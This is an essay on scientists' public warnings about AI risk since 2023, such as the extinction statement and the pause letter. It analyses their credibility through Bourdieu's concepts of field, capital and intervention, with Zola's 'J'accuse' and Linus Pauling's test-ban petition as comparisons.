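# Scientists' public warnings about AI risk and the credibility of AI safety research

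## What are scientists doing when they sign a warning about AI?

Since 2023, many of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) have signed public warnings about it. Most are open letters. One is a single sentence about human extinction, another is a scientific report that governments commissioned, and several came out of private meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. All of them touch on AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It is disputed whether the warnings have made people more willing to believe that research.

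The *Statement on AI Risk* shows how such a warning works. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement with a list of signatories on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatory listed is Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He made his career with neural networks, the mathematical models, loosely inspired by the brain, on which today's AI systems run. He had left Google that month, he said, to speak more freely about the technology's dangers.

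Newspapers covered the statement the same day, focusing on who had signed it. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had signed. He noted that both held the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, and that the third winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed. O'Brien named Hinton in the third paragraph of his Associated Press story, alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

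The statement is 22 words long and contains no evidence, no account of how an extinction might come about and no proposal. No newspaper would have reported the same words from an unknown programmer. Readers who came away more worried did so because of who had signed. The organisers intended this, as one stated aim of the statement's web page is to make it common knowledge how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Hinton's research bears on what neural networks can do, but much less on how governments should rank dangers, and calling something a "global priority" is a judgement about ranking. He was using recognition earned for his research to get a hearing on a partly different question.

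### The terms

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) developed a vocabulary for transactions of this kind. Its central term is *field*, meaning a social world, such as science or literature, with its own rules, rewards and ranking of members. Politika's encyclopaedia entry *Field* traces the word to physics, where a force field acts on everything inside it. Science differs from most other fields in its audience. A novelist can live on readers who have never written a novel, but other mathematicians read and judge a mathematician's proof, and they compete with its author for the same recognition.

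*Autonomy* is the degree to which members of a field judge one another by the field's own standards rather than those of money, the state or the media. Bourdieu (1991), in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, gives the example of Copernicus. Mathematical astronomy in the sixteenth century still belonged to religion and philosophy, so anyone who defended the new account of the heavens also had to defend the right of astronomers to settle the question among themselves. Bourdieu summed up this demand as "mathematics for mathematicians". A discipline gains autonomy as it accumulates knowledge that newcomers must master before anyone will listen to them. It loses autonomy where outside powers take a close interest, which they tend to do when its findings affect how a society sees itself. Sapiro, in *Rethinking the Concept of Autonomy for the Sociology of Symbolic Goods*, points out that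 sociologists also use the word for the right of a profession such as medicine to admit and discipline its own members. AI researchers have no such professional body, and "autonomy" here has Bourdieu's meaning.

The opposite of autonomy is *heteronomy*, in which outside interests, such as a company's, shape what counts as success or truth in a field. Economics is a mild case. According to the Politika entry, a study by Frédéric Lebaron found French economists divided between "pure" theorists who were highly recognized by colleagues and others whose influence came from political posts, consulting or jobs in firms. Late in life, Bourdieu warned in *Science of Science and Reflexivity* of a stronger form, in which industrial corporations take control of whole areas of research for monopolies and profit.

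*Scientific capital* is a scientist's standing, the recognition earned from peers that others accept as a reason to listen. Bourdieu divided it into two parts. One is recognition by "peer competitors" for particular successes, such as solving a problem that the field regards as important. The other is authority that an institution, usually a university, confers through a chair or a title. The first tends to turn into the second over time, and the two then become hard to tell apart, because colleagues who know a scientist's position interpret the scientist's results in light of it. Hinton has the first kind through his citations and prize, and the second through his professorship.

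Standing of this sort does not carry over easily to other fields. Schirone (2023), in *Field, capital, and habitus*, a review of how researchers have used Bourdieu's ideas to study science, explains that scientific capital is "legal tender" only within its own field. The signature page of the extinction statement, for example, labels each name as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Martin Hellman, who won the Turing Award for cryptography, is in the second group. The organisers evidently thought that readers would want to know which kind of eminence each signatory had.

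*Conversion* means using capital earned in one field to gain influence in another, usually with some loss. Bourdieu's example is the American quarrel over adding fluoride to drinking water. Health officials thought only they were competent to decide. Many of their opponents were scientists, whom the officials accused of straying beyond their expertise. Whoever won that argument about competence would also decide what laypeople drank, so Bourdieu called the prize a political power "exercised in the name of science". The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, invoked a closer precedent in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It cited J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later called for international coordination to prevent nuclear war.

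An *intervention* is a public act, such as a letter, statement, report or communiqué, in which scientists use their standing to address a political question. Bourdieu also wrote about writers and scholars who did this, with Émile Zola as the model, and discussed how it affects their authority.

*Credibility* is the readiness of a given audience to believe a speaker. Unlike scientific capital, it depends on the relationship between the two, so the same scientist can have plenty of it with one audience and hardly any with another. David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge who helped to promote the extinction statement, told O'Brien that he had been mocked in earlier years for the concern that hundreds of eminent people were now endorsing. Krueger added that scientists had been slow to speak because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic".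 They were protecting their credibility with colleagues, regardless of what the public might have thought of them.

These terms describe a process but do not measure it. *Bourdieu and Literature*, a study of the method, finds the tests for autonomy "rather inexact" and notes that people struggle over the "rates of exchange" between kinds of capital, so there is no fixed rate to look up. Schirone reports two further criticisms. Gil Eyal holds that the theory is better suited to relations within a field than between fields, and conversion is a relation between fields. Michael Burawoy thinks Bourdieu overrated the independence of universities from the market. This second criticism matters a good deal for AI, because companies do much of the leading research.

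### The three audiences

A warning about AI reaches the public, policymakers and other researchers, and each has its own way of deciding whom to believe.

Most members of the public cannot check a technical claim, so they rely on names, titles and numbers, which news agencies supply. When Hinton signed a later letter, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) introduced him as the "Godfather of AI" and a Nobel laureate in physics. Headlines use fame in much the same way as scientific standing. Bloomberg's headline for the same letter, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), named the prince before the scientist.

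Policymakers also want to know who else supports the demand and what exactly they would have to do. A broad coalition can itself give them a reason to take a warning seriously. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publicised that later letter, it listed Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who stand far apart in American politics, along with seven former members of Congress from both parties. None of them knows more about neural networks than the average computer scientist, but sitting politicians can see from their support that the cause is politically safe to take up.

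Other researchers are the hardest audience to persuade because they can judge the evidence for themselves, or notice that there is none, and they compete with the signatories for recognition and money. Some of them also already had objections. Roose reported in May 2023 that sceptics thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers from existing systems. O'Brien recorded the complaint that AI makers' dire warnings advertise the power of their own products and draw attention away from rules on present harms.

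The three audiences judge differently, so the same act can help with one and hurt with another. The extinction statement was brief, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a menu of thirty proposals would have diluted the message. A short sentence fits in a news bulletin and allows people who disagree about what the danger is to sign together, but it offers no proposal for legislators to draft into law or claim for researchers to test. An official may see company executives' signatures as a sign that industry would accept regulation, while a sceptical academic sees salesmanship. Researchers can check a long report with hundreds of references, but few other people will read it. These are inferences from how each audience forms its opinions, and only surveys and experiments can show how large the effects are and sometimes whether they help or hurt.

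### The main interventions, 2023 to 2026

The dialogues in this list are an example of *track-two dialogue*: talks between unofficial but well-connected people from different countries, held beside formal diplomacy.

- March 2023: the pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for a halt of at least six months to the training of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
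- May 2023: the extinction statement came from the Center for AI Safety.
- From October 2023: the International Dialogues on AI Safety brought Chinese and Western scientists together, for the fifth time in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).
- 2025 and February 2026: two editions appeared of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that governments had requested at a summit at Bletchley Park in England.
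- September 2025: the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross.
- October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence, again from the Future of Life Institute, sought a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
- July 2026: Nobel laureates and other experts issued the Rome Declaration on AI in nuclear weapons operations, which Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, describes.
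- July 2026: in "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.

### Whose standing, and whose credibility

The scientists who lead these efforts earned most of their standing by advancing computer science, and in many cases by making AI more capable. The press release for the extinction statement highlights signatories who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, the two most cited computer scientists, and the people behind AlphaGo (the program that beat the world's best Go players) and every version of GPT. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later promotes the superintelligence statement in the same way, citing five Nobel laureates and "the two most cited scientists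 of all time". Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and International AI Safety Report (2026), the press notice for its second edition, introduces him as a Turing Award winner.

AI safety research is a different and much smaller field, with its own problems, conferences and sources of money, and it is still becoming established. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which came out of an international meeting in May 2026, ranks the problems the participants consider most urgent. It is meant to attract enough public and private investment for safety work to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The organisers of the warnings have a stake in the field's growth. The Center for AI Safety describes its mission as "research, field-building, and advocacy", where advocacy means publicly supporting a policy rather than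 reporting findings. One of the demands in the pause letter was public funding for technical AI safety research.

Scientists who sign a warning about AI draw on reputations they earned in a large field, but much of the gain or loss goes to the small field of AI safety research. If a warning turns out to be mistaken, or merely looks foolish to colleagues, Hinton's work on neural networks is no less sound and he keeps his Turing Award. A young researcher applying for a grant to study how AI systems might escape human control has no such reputation to fall back on, and the reviewers may well have the warning in mind. A successful warning could help the same applicant just as much by making the topic respectable. In either case, the young researcher may have had no say in the warning.

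The two fields do overlap. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and also founded a research centre, CHAI, whose goal, according to its *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". If a warning damages the reputation of safety research, it also damages that of Russell's own centre. Yet the press release lists Russell among its notable signatories for the textbook and does not mention the centre. Hendrycks also works in both fields.

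The standing of the larger field is also not purely scientific in Bourdieu's sense. AlphaGo and GPT are research achievements, but they are also products of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which supplied the computers and the salaries. Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman both signed the statement as chief executives of AI companies, yet the page lists Hassabis as an AI scientist and Altman as a notable figure, which shows how hard it is to separate scientific standing from corporate standing. By July 2026, a company job was the credential shared by all the initial signatories of one letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 people who had signed when it appeared worked at companies building the most advanced models.

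## Does entering politics use up scientific authority or strengthen it?

In Bourdieu's history of how French writers and scholars entered politics, people who had long refused to serve any government or party could speak with an authority that politicians lacked, and speaking made their independence more secure. His term "conversion" suggests instead that scientists who sign a political letter trade away some of their standing for influence. On his account, the effect depends largely on how independent the speakers are before they act and whether they stay independent afterwards.

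### How independence becomes political authority

In *The Rules of Art*, Bourdieu (1996) based the argument on nineteenth-century French literature. Its writers first had to free themselves from the people who paid them. Under the monarchy they had depended on the state and the aristocracy. Wider literacy and better printing then gave them a paying public with its own demands. According to the chapter *Autonomy* in *Bourdieu and Literature*, some writers turned away from the buying public too from about 1830 and began to compete with one another in originality. They judged a novel good if other good novelists admired it, and were suspicious of novels that sold well.

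Many of these writers also gave up politics. Almost all French writers had shared the hopes that led to the 1848 revolution, and its failure disillusioned them. Young writers in the 1820s had already been wary of the earlier "men of letters", whom they blamed for the ideas of the French Revolution and the excesses of the Terror. One generation's political involvement had damaged the reputation of the whole occupation. Gustave Flaubert and writers like him accepted only the judgement of their equals and stayed out of public affairs.

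Bourdieu argued that this withdrawal made later interventions possible. A writer who plainly wanted nothing from ministers could accuse one without seeming to be after a post. The writer invoked values that colleagues already lived by, above all truth, in a matter that the government wanted to settle by reasons of state. This claimed for the whole field the right to put truth before the state's interests. The accusation therefore relied on the field's independence and publicly reasserted it.

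In the book's postscript, cited here in its Spanish translation, *Por un corporativismo de lo universal*, Bourdieu (1994) draws on this history to set two conditions for being an intellectual. The person must have authority from an independent field and follow that field's rules, and must use this authority in a political struggle. Bourdieu thought that greater independence, including greater freedom to criticise those in power, made political action more effective. This contradicts the common assumption that the two conditions conflict and that a scientist therefore has to choose between good science and political effect.

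Bourdieu did not extend this to every scholar who goes into politics. He defined the intellectual as someone who intervenes in politics and then goes back to work. François Guizot, a historian, and Alphonse de Lamartine, a poet, instead became politicians and acted with a politician's authority. Others, often of the second rank among their peers, exchanged their place in their field for a political one and then made fun of unworldly theorists. Bourdieu thought that what they received in return was "necessarily devalued".

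### Zola and the Dreyfus affair

In December 1894 a French court martial convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish artillery captain, of passing military secrets to Germany, and the army sent him to Devil's Island. Two years later Georges Picquart, the head of army intelligence, found evidence that another officer, Ferdinand Esterhazy, had written the note used to convict Dreyfus. Picquart's superiors transferred him, and on 11 January 1898 a court martial acquitted Esterhazy. Two days later Émile Zola replied with "J'accuse", an open letter to the president of the Republic on the front page of the newspaper *L'Aurore*. He named the officers and handwriting experts he held responsible and pointed out that he was exposing himself to prosecution for libel.

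Zola was by then one of the most widely read novelists in France, and his sales made purists suspect him of vulgarity. Bourdieu doubted that Zola would have escaped that suspicion if he had not used his authority to support political causes. Zola had made this kind of statement before. As a young critic, he had defended the painter Édouard Manet against hostile reviewers in much the same tone, presenting himself as a disinterested passer-by who sees a man being stoned and writes down the truth about it.

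Scholars and scientists soon joined Zola. The day after his letter appeared, *L'Aurore* began printing a petition for a review of the Dreyfus verdict, and many signatories put their degrees and posts after their names. Sapiro (2012), in *Modelos de intervenção política dos intelectuais*, regards the way signatories pooled their recognition as the real innovation of the affair. Opponents attacked the signatories' right to speak and popularised the word "intellectuals" as an insult. The novelist Maurice Barrès suggested that most signatories were obscure graduates following their professors. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière complained that specialists were speaking with great authority about things they knew nothing about, and that science gives nobody the right to govern others.

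In reply to Brunetière, the sociologist Émile Durkheim conceded that he and his colleagues had acted more as men than as specialists. But he argued that practising scientific method had accustomed them to withhold judgement until they felt well informed, so they gave in less easily to the crowd or to the prestige of authority. On this view, a chemist's habits of judgement are relevant to a court martial even though knowledge of chemistry is not. The claim is modest and hard to verify for any particular signatory.

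In February 1898 a Paris court convicted Zola of libel for the letter and sentenced him to a year in prison and a fine of 3,000 francs, while crowds outside shouted for his death. A higher court quashed the verdict on a technicality, but he lost the retrial in July and fled to England for almost a year. The Legion of Honour suspended him, and bailiffs auctioned his furniture to pay damages to the handwriting experts. The high court annulled Dreyfus's conviction in 1899, but a new court martial convicted him again, and he went free only because the president pardoned him. The high court cleared Dreyfus in 1906, four years after Zola's death, and in 1908 the state moved Zola's remains to the Panthéon, the national mausoleum.

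In the summer of 1898, Zola seemed to have ruined himself. By 1908 he was widely seen as a moral authority, at least in the half of the country that had come to support Dreyfus. Bourdieu explained this outcome by the independence of literature, but it also mattered that Dreyfus was innocent and that this came out within a decade. If Zola had been wrong about Esterhazy, he would have been just as independent, but few people would now remember him as a defender of truth.

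### Three predictions

Bourdieu's general view of capital was less hopeful than his view of Zola. He held that a gain in one area always requires a loss in another, as if social energy obeyed a law of conservation. According to *Autonomy*, recognition can later turn into money, but only with further loss or effort. A long delay before the reward also helps the original act pass as disinterested, because a writer who is rewarded at once looks like someone who wrote for the reward.

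These ideas lead to three different predictions about scientists who intervene in politics.

One view is that scientists use up some of their authority each time they sign a public letter, whatever its content. A scientist who signs ten letters will therefore get less attention for the tenth than for the first. People who hold this view would advise scientists to keep quiet until the matter is serious enough.

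On the growth view, scientists' authority increases when they use it independently. The number of letters they sign matters less than whether they follow their own standards, so signing one letter to serve a sponsor could harm their authority more than signing ten independently.

The drift view concerns what happens to the speaker. Bourdieu called the intellectual an unstable combination, liable to "regression" into one of its parts. A scientist may return to the laboratory for good, or may become a journalist, a politician or a hired expert. In the second case, audiences from then on judge the person's statements as they would any politician's or consultant's. Bourdieu expected outside interests to enter a field through the members who do worst by its own standards, since they have the most to gain from different rules.

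Zola's case makes the first two views easier to reconcile. The conservation principle requires a loss, and Zola lost money, honours and a year to exile, but he kept his reputation for honesty. His losses probably improved that reputation, because they made it hard to believe that he had written the letter for gain. Scientists who lose nothing by a warning, or who gain by it, cannot offer this kind of evidence of their honesty.

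The three predictions also differ in how soon they can be tested. Experiments on advocacy can detect an immediate loss of trust among listeners, but none runs long enough to detect a vindication like Zola's, which took ten years.

In the postscript, first published in 1992, Bourdieu feared that scientists and writers were becoming less willing to intervene in public debate as Zola had, and less able to do so effectively. Specialisation had made researchers wary of large questions. Officials with technical training had taken over many decisions, and most citizens left the matter to them. Journalists now decided which public acts counted. He noted that a demonstration now succeeded by appearing in the newspapers and above all on television, and that organisers had begun to design demonstrations for reporters. Petitions and open letters depend on the press too, because hardly anyone sees them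 until a newspaper reports them.

Eyal and Buchholz (2010), in *From the Sociology of Intellectuals to the Sociology of Interventions*, report a study of opinion in the American media by Ronald Jacobs and Eleanor Townsley, which found that outside influence had grown over time on television talk shows but not in the opinion pages of the major newspapers. They also discuss Richard Posner's description of public commentary as a market without quality control. Posner argued that publishing an opinion article takes little effort and that commentators suffer no real consequences for false predictions because people rarely go back to check. If he is right, scientists may be able to issue mistaken warnings for a long time without losing much authority, and they may not gain any from accurate ones.

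### Linus Pauling's petition

The theory comes mostly from novelists, but the case of the American chemist Linus Pauling tests it on a scientist and resembles the AI letters in several ways. Pauling had won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the chemical bond. In May 1957 he drafted an appeal against nuclear weapons tests with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. The signatories said that every test spread more radioactive material over the world, and that the added radiation would damage people's health and cause more children to be born with serious defects. They called on governments to agree at once to stop testing, and said they had a special responsibility to make the dangers known because they knew them.

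About 2,000 American scientists signed the petition within a few weeks. Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, then collected signatures abroad, and in January 1958 they presented it to the United Nations with 9,235 names from more than forty countries. Later signatures brought the total above 11,000. Other scientists with the same worries preferred to talk privately at the Pugwash conferences, which began in the summer of 1957.

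President Eisenhower told reporters in June 1957 that scientists seemed to be arguing outside their own field of competence, and that it looked like "almost an organized affair". The first remark repeated Brunetière's complaint and the second questioned whether the signatories were acting independently, but neither addressed fallout. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee pursued the second point in 1960, when it summoned Pauling and demanded the names of the people who had helped him gather signatures. He refused, saying that he feared reprisals against them, and the senators eventually dropped the matter. The officials evidently agreed with Bourdieu that the petition's authority depended on the signatories' independence, since that was what they attacked.

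Some scientists disputed Pauling's claims about fallout. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, debated him on television in February 1958 and argued that the danger was tiny. Pauling was better qualified to speak on the subject than Zola was on military justice, because he had shown in 1949 that sickle-cell anaemia comes from an abnormal molecule. But he was not a specialist in radiation, and in the 1950s nobody had good measurements of how very small doses affect large populations.

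In 1958, under pressure from the president and trustees of the California Institute of Technology, Pauling gave up his post as head of its chemistry division, which he had held for two decades. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing later that year. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and in 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. On 10 October 1963, the day the treaty came into force, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize for 1962. *Life* magazine called the award "a weird insult from Norway". His institute responded coolly, and within weeks he announced that he was leaving for a policy centre in Santa Barbara that had no laboratories.

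Pauling's case offers some support for each prediction. He lost standing with his employer and with Congress, as the spending view predicts. Support among scientists grew from 2,000 names to more than 9,000 in about seven months, which fits the growth view. His move to a centre without laboratories looks like drift, although he later returned to university research.

The Peace Prize is limited evidence that politics strengthened Pauling's authority, because the Norwegian parliament appoints the committee that awards it. The prize shows that a political body esteemed him, but not what chemists thought of him. The petition also doesn't explain all his troubles, since the State Department had already refused him a passport in 1952 because it suspected him of communist sympathies. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also contributed to the treaty. The case does show fairly clearly that audiences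 can differ widely, since officials and trustees treated Pauling as a liability in the same years that thousands of scientists were willing to sign his petition.

### Objections to Bourdieu

Bourdieu expected people to suspect that intellectuals who defend their independence are defending their privileges. He accepted the charge but argued that everyone else benefits too. Scientists can defeat a rival only with better arguments and evidence, so by protecting the conditions of their work they also protect reasoned argument. He called this a "corporatism of the universal". Fowler (2020) treats it as one of the two central ideas in Bourdieu's theory of how societies change, the other being the role of prophets who overturn accepted belief.

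The sociologist Dick Pels argued in *Knowledge politics and anti-politics* (1995) that the independence of experts is useful and dangerous for the same reasons. Freeing some people to do research and speak makes them better at both than others, but it also leads them to speak in other people's place and gives them an interest in keeping those people dependent on them. Pels wrote that Bourdieu clearly saw the threats to scientists from the state, the market and the media, but paid little attention to the threat that experts' power poses to everyone else.

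Pels also criticized Bourdieu's method. When Bourdieu described the intellectual as someone who serves both truth and a political cause, he seemed to be reporting a historical fact, but he was also telling intellectuals how to behave. A reader who takes Zola's case as proof that independence strengthens authority may therefore be mistaking a recommendation for a finding.

Pels wanted to keep science independent but have other professions watch it with some distrust, as scientists watch one another and as scientists and politicians should watch each other. For a warning about AI, this means asking what the signatories would gain if governments did as they asked. The research money that the pause letter requested may well be needed, but a legislator who has read Pels would also consider who was likely to receive it. Bourdieu's answer, that intellectuals must prove their good faith by the ends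 they serve, does not help that legislator much, because those ends can be judged only afterwards.

Eyal and Buchholz object to the question. From about 1900 to 1980, they argue, sociologists of intellectuals mainly asked whether these people were loyal to truth, their class or their employer. Researchers never settled this, partly because they belonged to the group they were trying to define. Eyal and Buchholz propose studying the intervention, meaning how a piece of knowledge comes to have an effect in public, rather than the person. They also reject the picture of a calm world of ideas from which a scientist takes a "daring plunge" into politics. They think much public expertise develops where the boundary between science and politics is unclear, and that it belongs to a network of people, instruments and institutions.

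The French Muscular Dystrophy Association gained a say in decisions without the backing of a famous scientist. Doctors knew little about the disease, so patients' families and researchers had to learn about it together. Something similar happened in the dispute over nuclear testing. Barry Commoner, who helped draft Pauling's petition against the tests, also helped found a citizens' committee in St Louis in 1958. The committee collected children's milk teeth by post, and its researchers found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions. Parents could take part, and other scientists could repeat the measurements. The petition offered neither opportunity, so readers had to decide whether they trusted the signatories. If authority can be built during an intervention in this way, it makes less sense to think of it as a stock that scientists bring with them and use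 up.

But the objection applies less well to the AI warnings, or at least to the short ones. The extinction statement had little to support it except its signatories, and for such statements the older question about the signatories' standing and loyalties is still the right one.

### Sapiro's eight kinds of intervention

Sapiro keeps Bourdieu's framework but drops the single heroic figure. Looking at France in the twentieth century, Sapiro distinguishes political interventions by three factors.

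How people intervene in politics depends partly on their symbolic capital, the recognition that lends weight to a name. People with a great deal of it can act alone, and they tend to speak in moral and apparently unpolitical terms. People with less form groups and issue loud manifestos, while a petition adds up the recognition of many individuals. It also matters whether the recognition belongs to the name or to a title. Jean-Paul Sartre, who refused the Nobel Prize in Literature, explained that signing "Jean-Paul Sartre" was not the same as signing "Jean-Paul Sartre, Nobel Prize winner". The organisers of the AI letters, by contrast, advertise their signatories' prizes.

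Another factor is independence from political demand. Parties, churches and companies all try to enlist intellectuals for their own purposes. Sapiro counts experts who give a government "neutral" advice as responding to such demand, because the government sets the question and the experts have to give up some freedom to criticise.

The last factor is specialisation. Specialists usually justify their claims by citing their knowledge and often act through organisations, whereas generalists appeal to values such as justice and risk being accused of meddling. Each factor can take two forms, which gives eight types.

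| Basis of the intervention | Much symbolic capital | Little symbolic capital |
|---|---|---|
| General values, independent | The critical intellectual, such as Zola or Sartre | The protest group or avant-garde, such as the Surrealists |
| General values, serving an authority | The moralising guardian of order, such as Brunetière | The general intellectual of a church or party |
| Special knowledge, independent | The "specific intellectual", such as the philosopher Michel Foucault on prisons | The specialised protest group, such as a French association founded in 1972 to give immigrants legal help |
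| Special knowledge, serving an authority | The expert whom leaders consult | The specialist who works within an institution or party |

Sapiro treats these as ideal types, simplified models that real cases only approach. One person can move between them or fit two at once. Bengio, for example, comes close to the consulted expert when he chairs a report for governments, and to a critical intellectual when he signs the extinction statement. An audience may carry its opinion of him from one role into the other, so officials who disliked the statement may read the report with more suspicion.

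Texts with the same form can also differ in type. During the French strikes of December 1995, *Le Monde* printed two petitions by intellectuals within ten days. One supported the main lines of the government's social security plan, using expert arguments about contributions and health spending. The other supported the strikers on grounds of equality and public service. Both were short texts followed by lists of well-known names, but Sapiro places the first nearer the expert and the second nearer the critical intellectual.

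According to Sapiro, the prophetic style of Zola and Sartre declined from the 1960s as expertise became more specialised. Foucault proposed that intellectuals should criticise only from within their own areas of knowledge. Bourdieu added that specialised knowledge is now too divided for one person to master and that researchers should act as a "collective intellectual", pooling their expertise as a research team does.

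### When an intervention should strengthen a field

The conditions below are an inference from these authors' arguments and from the cases of Zola and Pauling. None of these authors wrote a list of rules for scientists, and nobody has tested the conditions as a set.

- The field already has standards of its own, and the speakers rank high by them. Zola could draw on half a century of literary independence. AI safety research is much younger, and companies employ many of the people who do it.
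- The speakers carry on with their research and accept no office or fee from those whom the warning helps. Otherwise audiences will come to see them as politicians or consultants.
- They separate what they know as specialists from what they judge as citizens. Pauling knew more than most people about molecules and disease, but whether the Soviet Union would keep to a treaty was a different matter.
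- They lose something by speaking, or at least gain nothing. On Pels's argument, a request for money for their own field weakens a warning even where the money is needed.
- They act together, and nobody can reasonably see the campaign as one person's bid for leadership. Bourdieu thought that attempts to mobilise intellectuals would fail for as long as that suspicion was possible.
- Outsiders can check the claim. This condition comes from Pels, who wanted professions to keep an eye on one another, and from Eyal and Buchholz, whose examples work through shared evidence more than through famous names.
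- Events bear the speakers out while people still remember what they said. This follows from the cases more than from the theory, and it is the condition that scientists control least. It is also awkward for anyone who warns of a catastrophe, because if governments act and nothing happens, the public may conclude that there was never any danger.

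## What did the 2023 pause letter gain, and what did it cost?

The pause letter attracted far more attention than its organisers had expected, but no AI company paused. Other researchers also objected to it, including some whose work it cited in support. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute published it on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### What the institute asked for

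The letter began by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, and a footnote listed twelve books and papers as evidence. It argued that such systems call for careful planning, but that companies were racing to build models that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. It then asked four rhetorical questions, about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, and the "loss of control of our civilization", and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not settle them. The letter also cited a recent statement by OpenAI that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and argued that this point had come.

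The Future of Life Institute called for a public, verifiable six-month pause that included every key developer. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors, that made any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. A footnote in the letter cites human cloning and research that makes viruses more dangerous as precedents.

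The letter also has a second set of demands, addressed to policymakers as well as developers. They include new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, audits, and legal liability for harm. None of these depends on a pause, so a reader could support them all and still oppose the pause.

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI*, published on 31 March 2023, suggested measuring this by the amount of computation in a training run, with the pause applying above a limit, but did not propose a figure for the limit.

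### How the institute collected the names

Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several AI organisations and experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories, who made up almost the entire list, first heard of the letter when someone asked them to sign the finished text. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication.

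The online form accepted false signatures. Before the launch, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre of the institute told Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. After the launch, Altman's name appeared again, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also lists false signatures for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun of Meta. The institute then kept collecting signatures but displayed them only after staff had checked them. It explained that someone had shared the letter on social media too early and that others had added names maliciously.

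Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of the list. The Future of Life Institute had confirmed the most prominent names directly, so distrusting the whole list went too far, but the reaction is understandable because the letter relied so heavily on who had signed. The institute could also have easily avoided the mistake. It now puts every signature it publishes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review.

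The number of signatures is uncertain too. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 on 31 March. A Future of Life Institute newsletter of the same date gave over 30,000. Struckman and Kupiec wrote in May that the letter had gained over 50,000 in less than two months. The institute's figure in September was again "more than 30,000", and the counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810 in August 2026.

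The backlog of unchecked names probably explains part of the discrepancy. In its FAQ of 31 March, the institute claimed signatures from over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which together exceed Reuters' total for that day. Some figures must count the signatures received and others only those displayed. This may also explain the 50,000 figure, but Struckman and Kupiec do not say where they found it. The institute's later count of about 31,800 is safer to use.

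### Why the early signatories signed

As students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, who seemed more likely to answer. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 signatories in person and offered questionnaires to those without time for an interview. The respondents included retired academics, law professors, chief executives and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results.

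Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Quite a few thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. Some also rejected much of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

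They all believed that companies were developing AI too fast, and wanted to say so publicly. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to reach regulators. Baeza-Yates signed because the main signatories were well enough known to make an impression on the public. The organisers had reasoned the same way, and this reasoning had little to do with the letter's argument.

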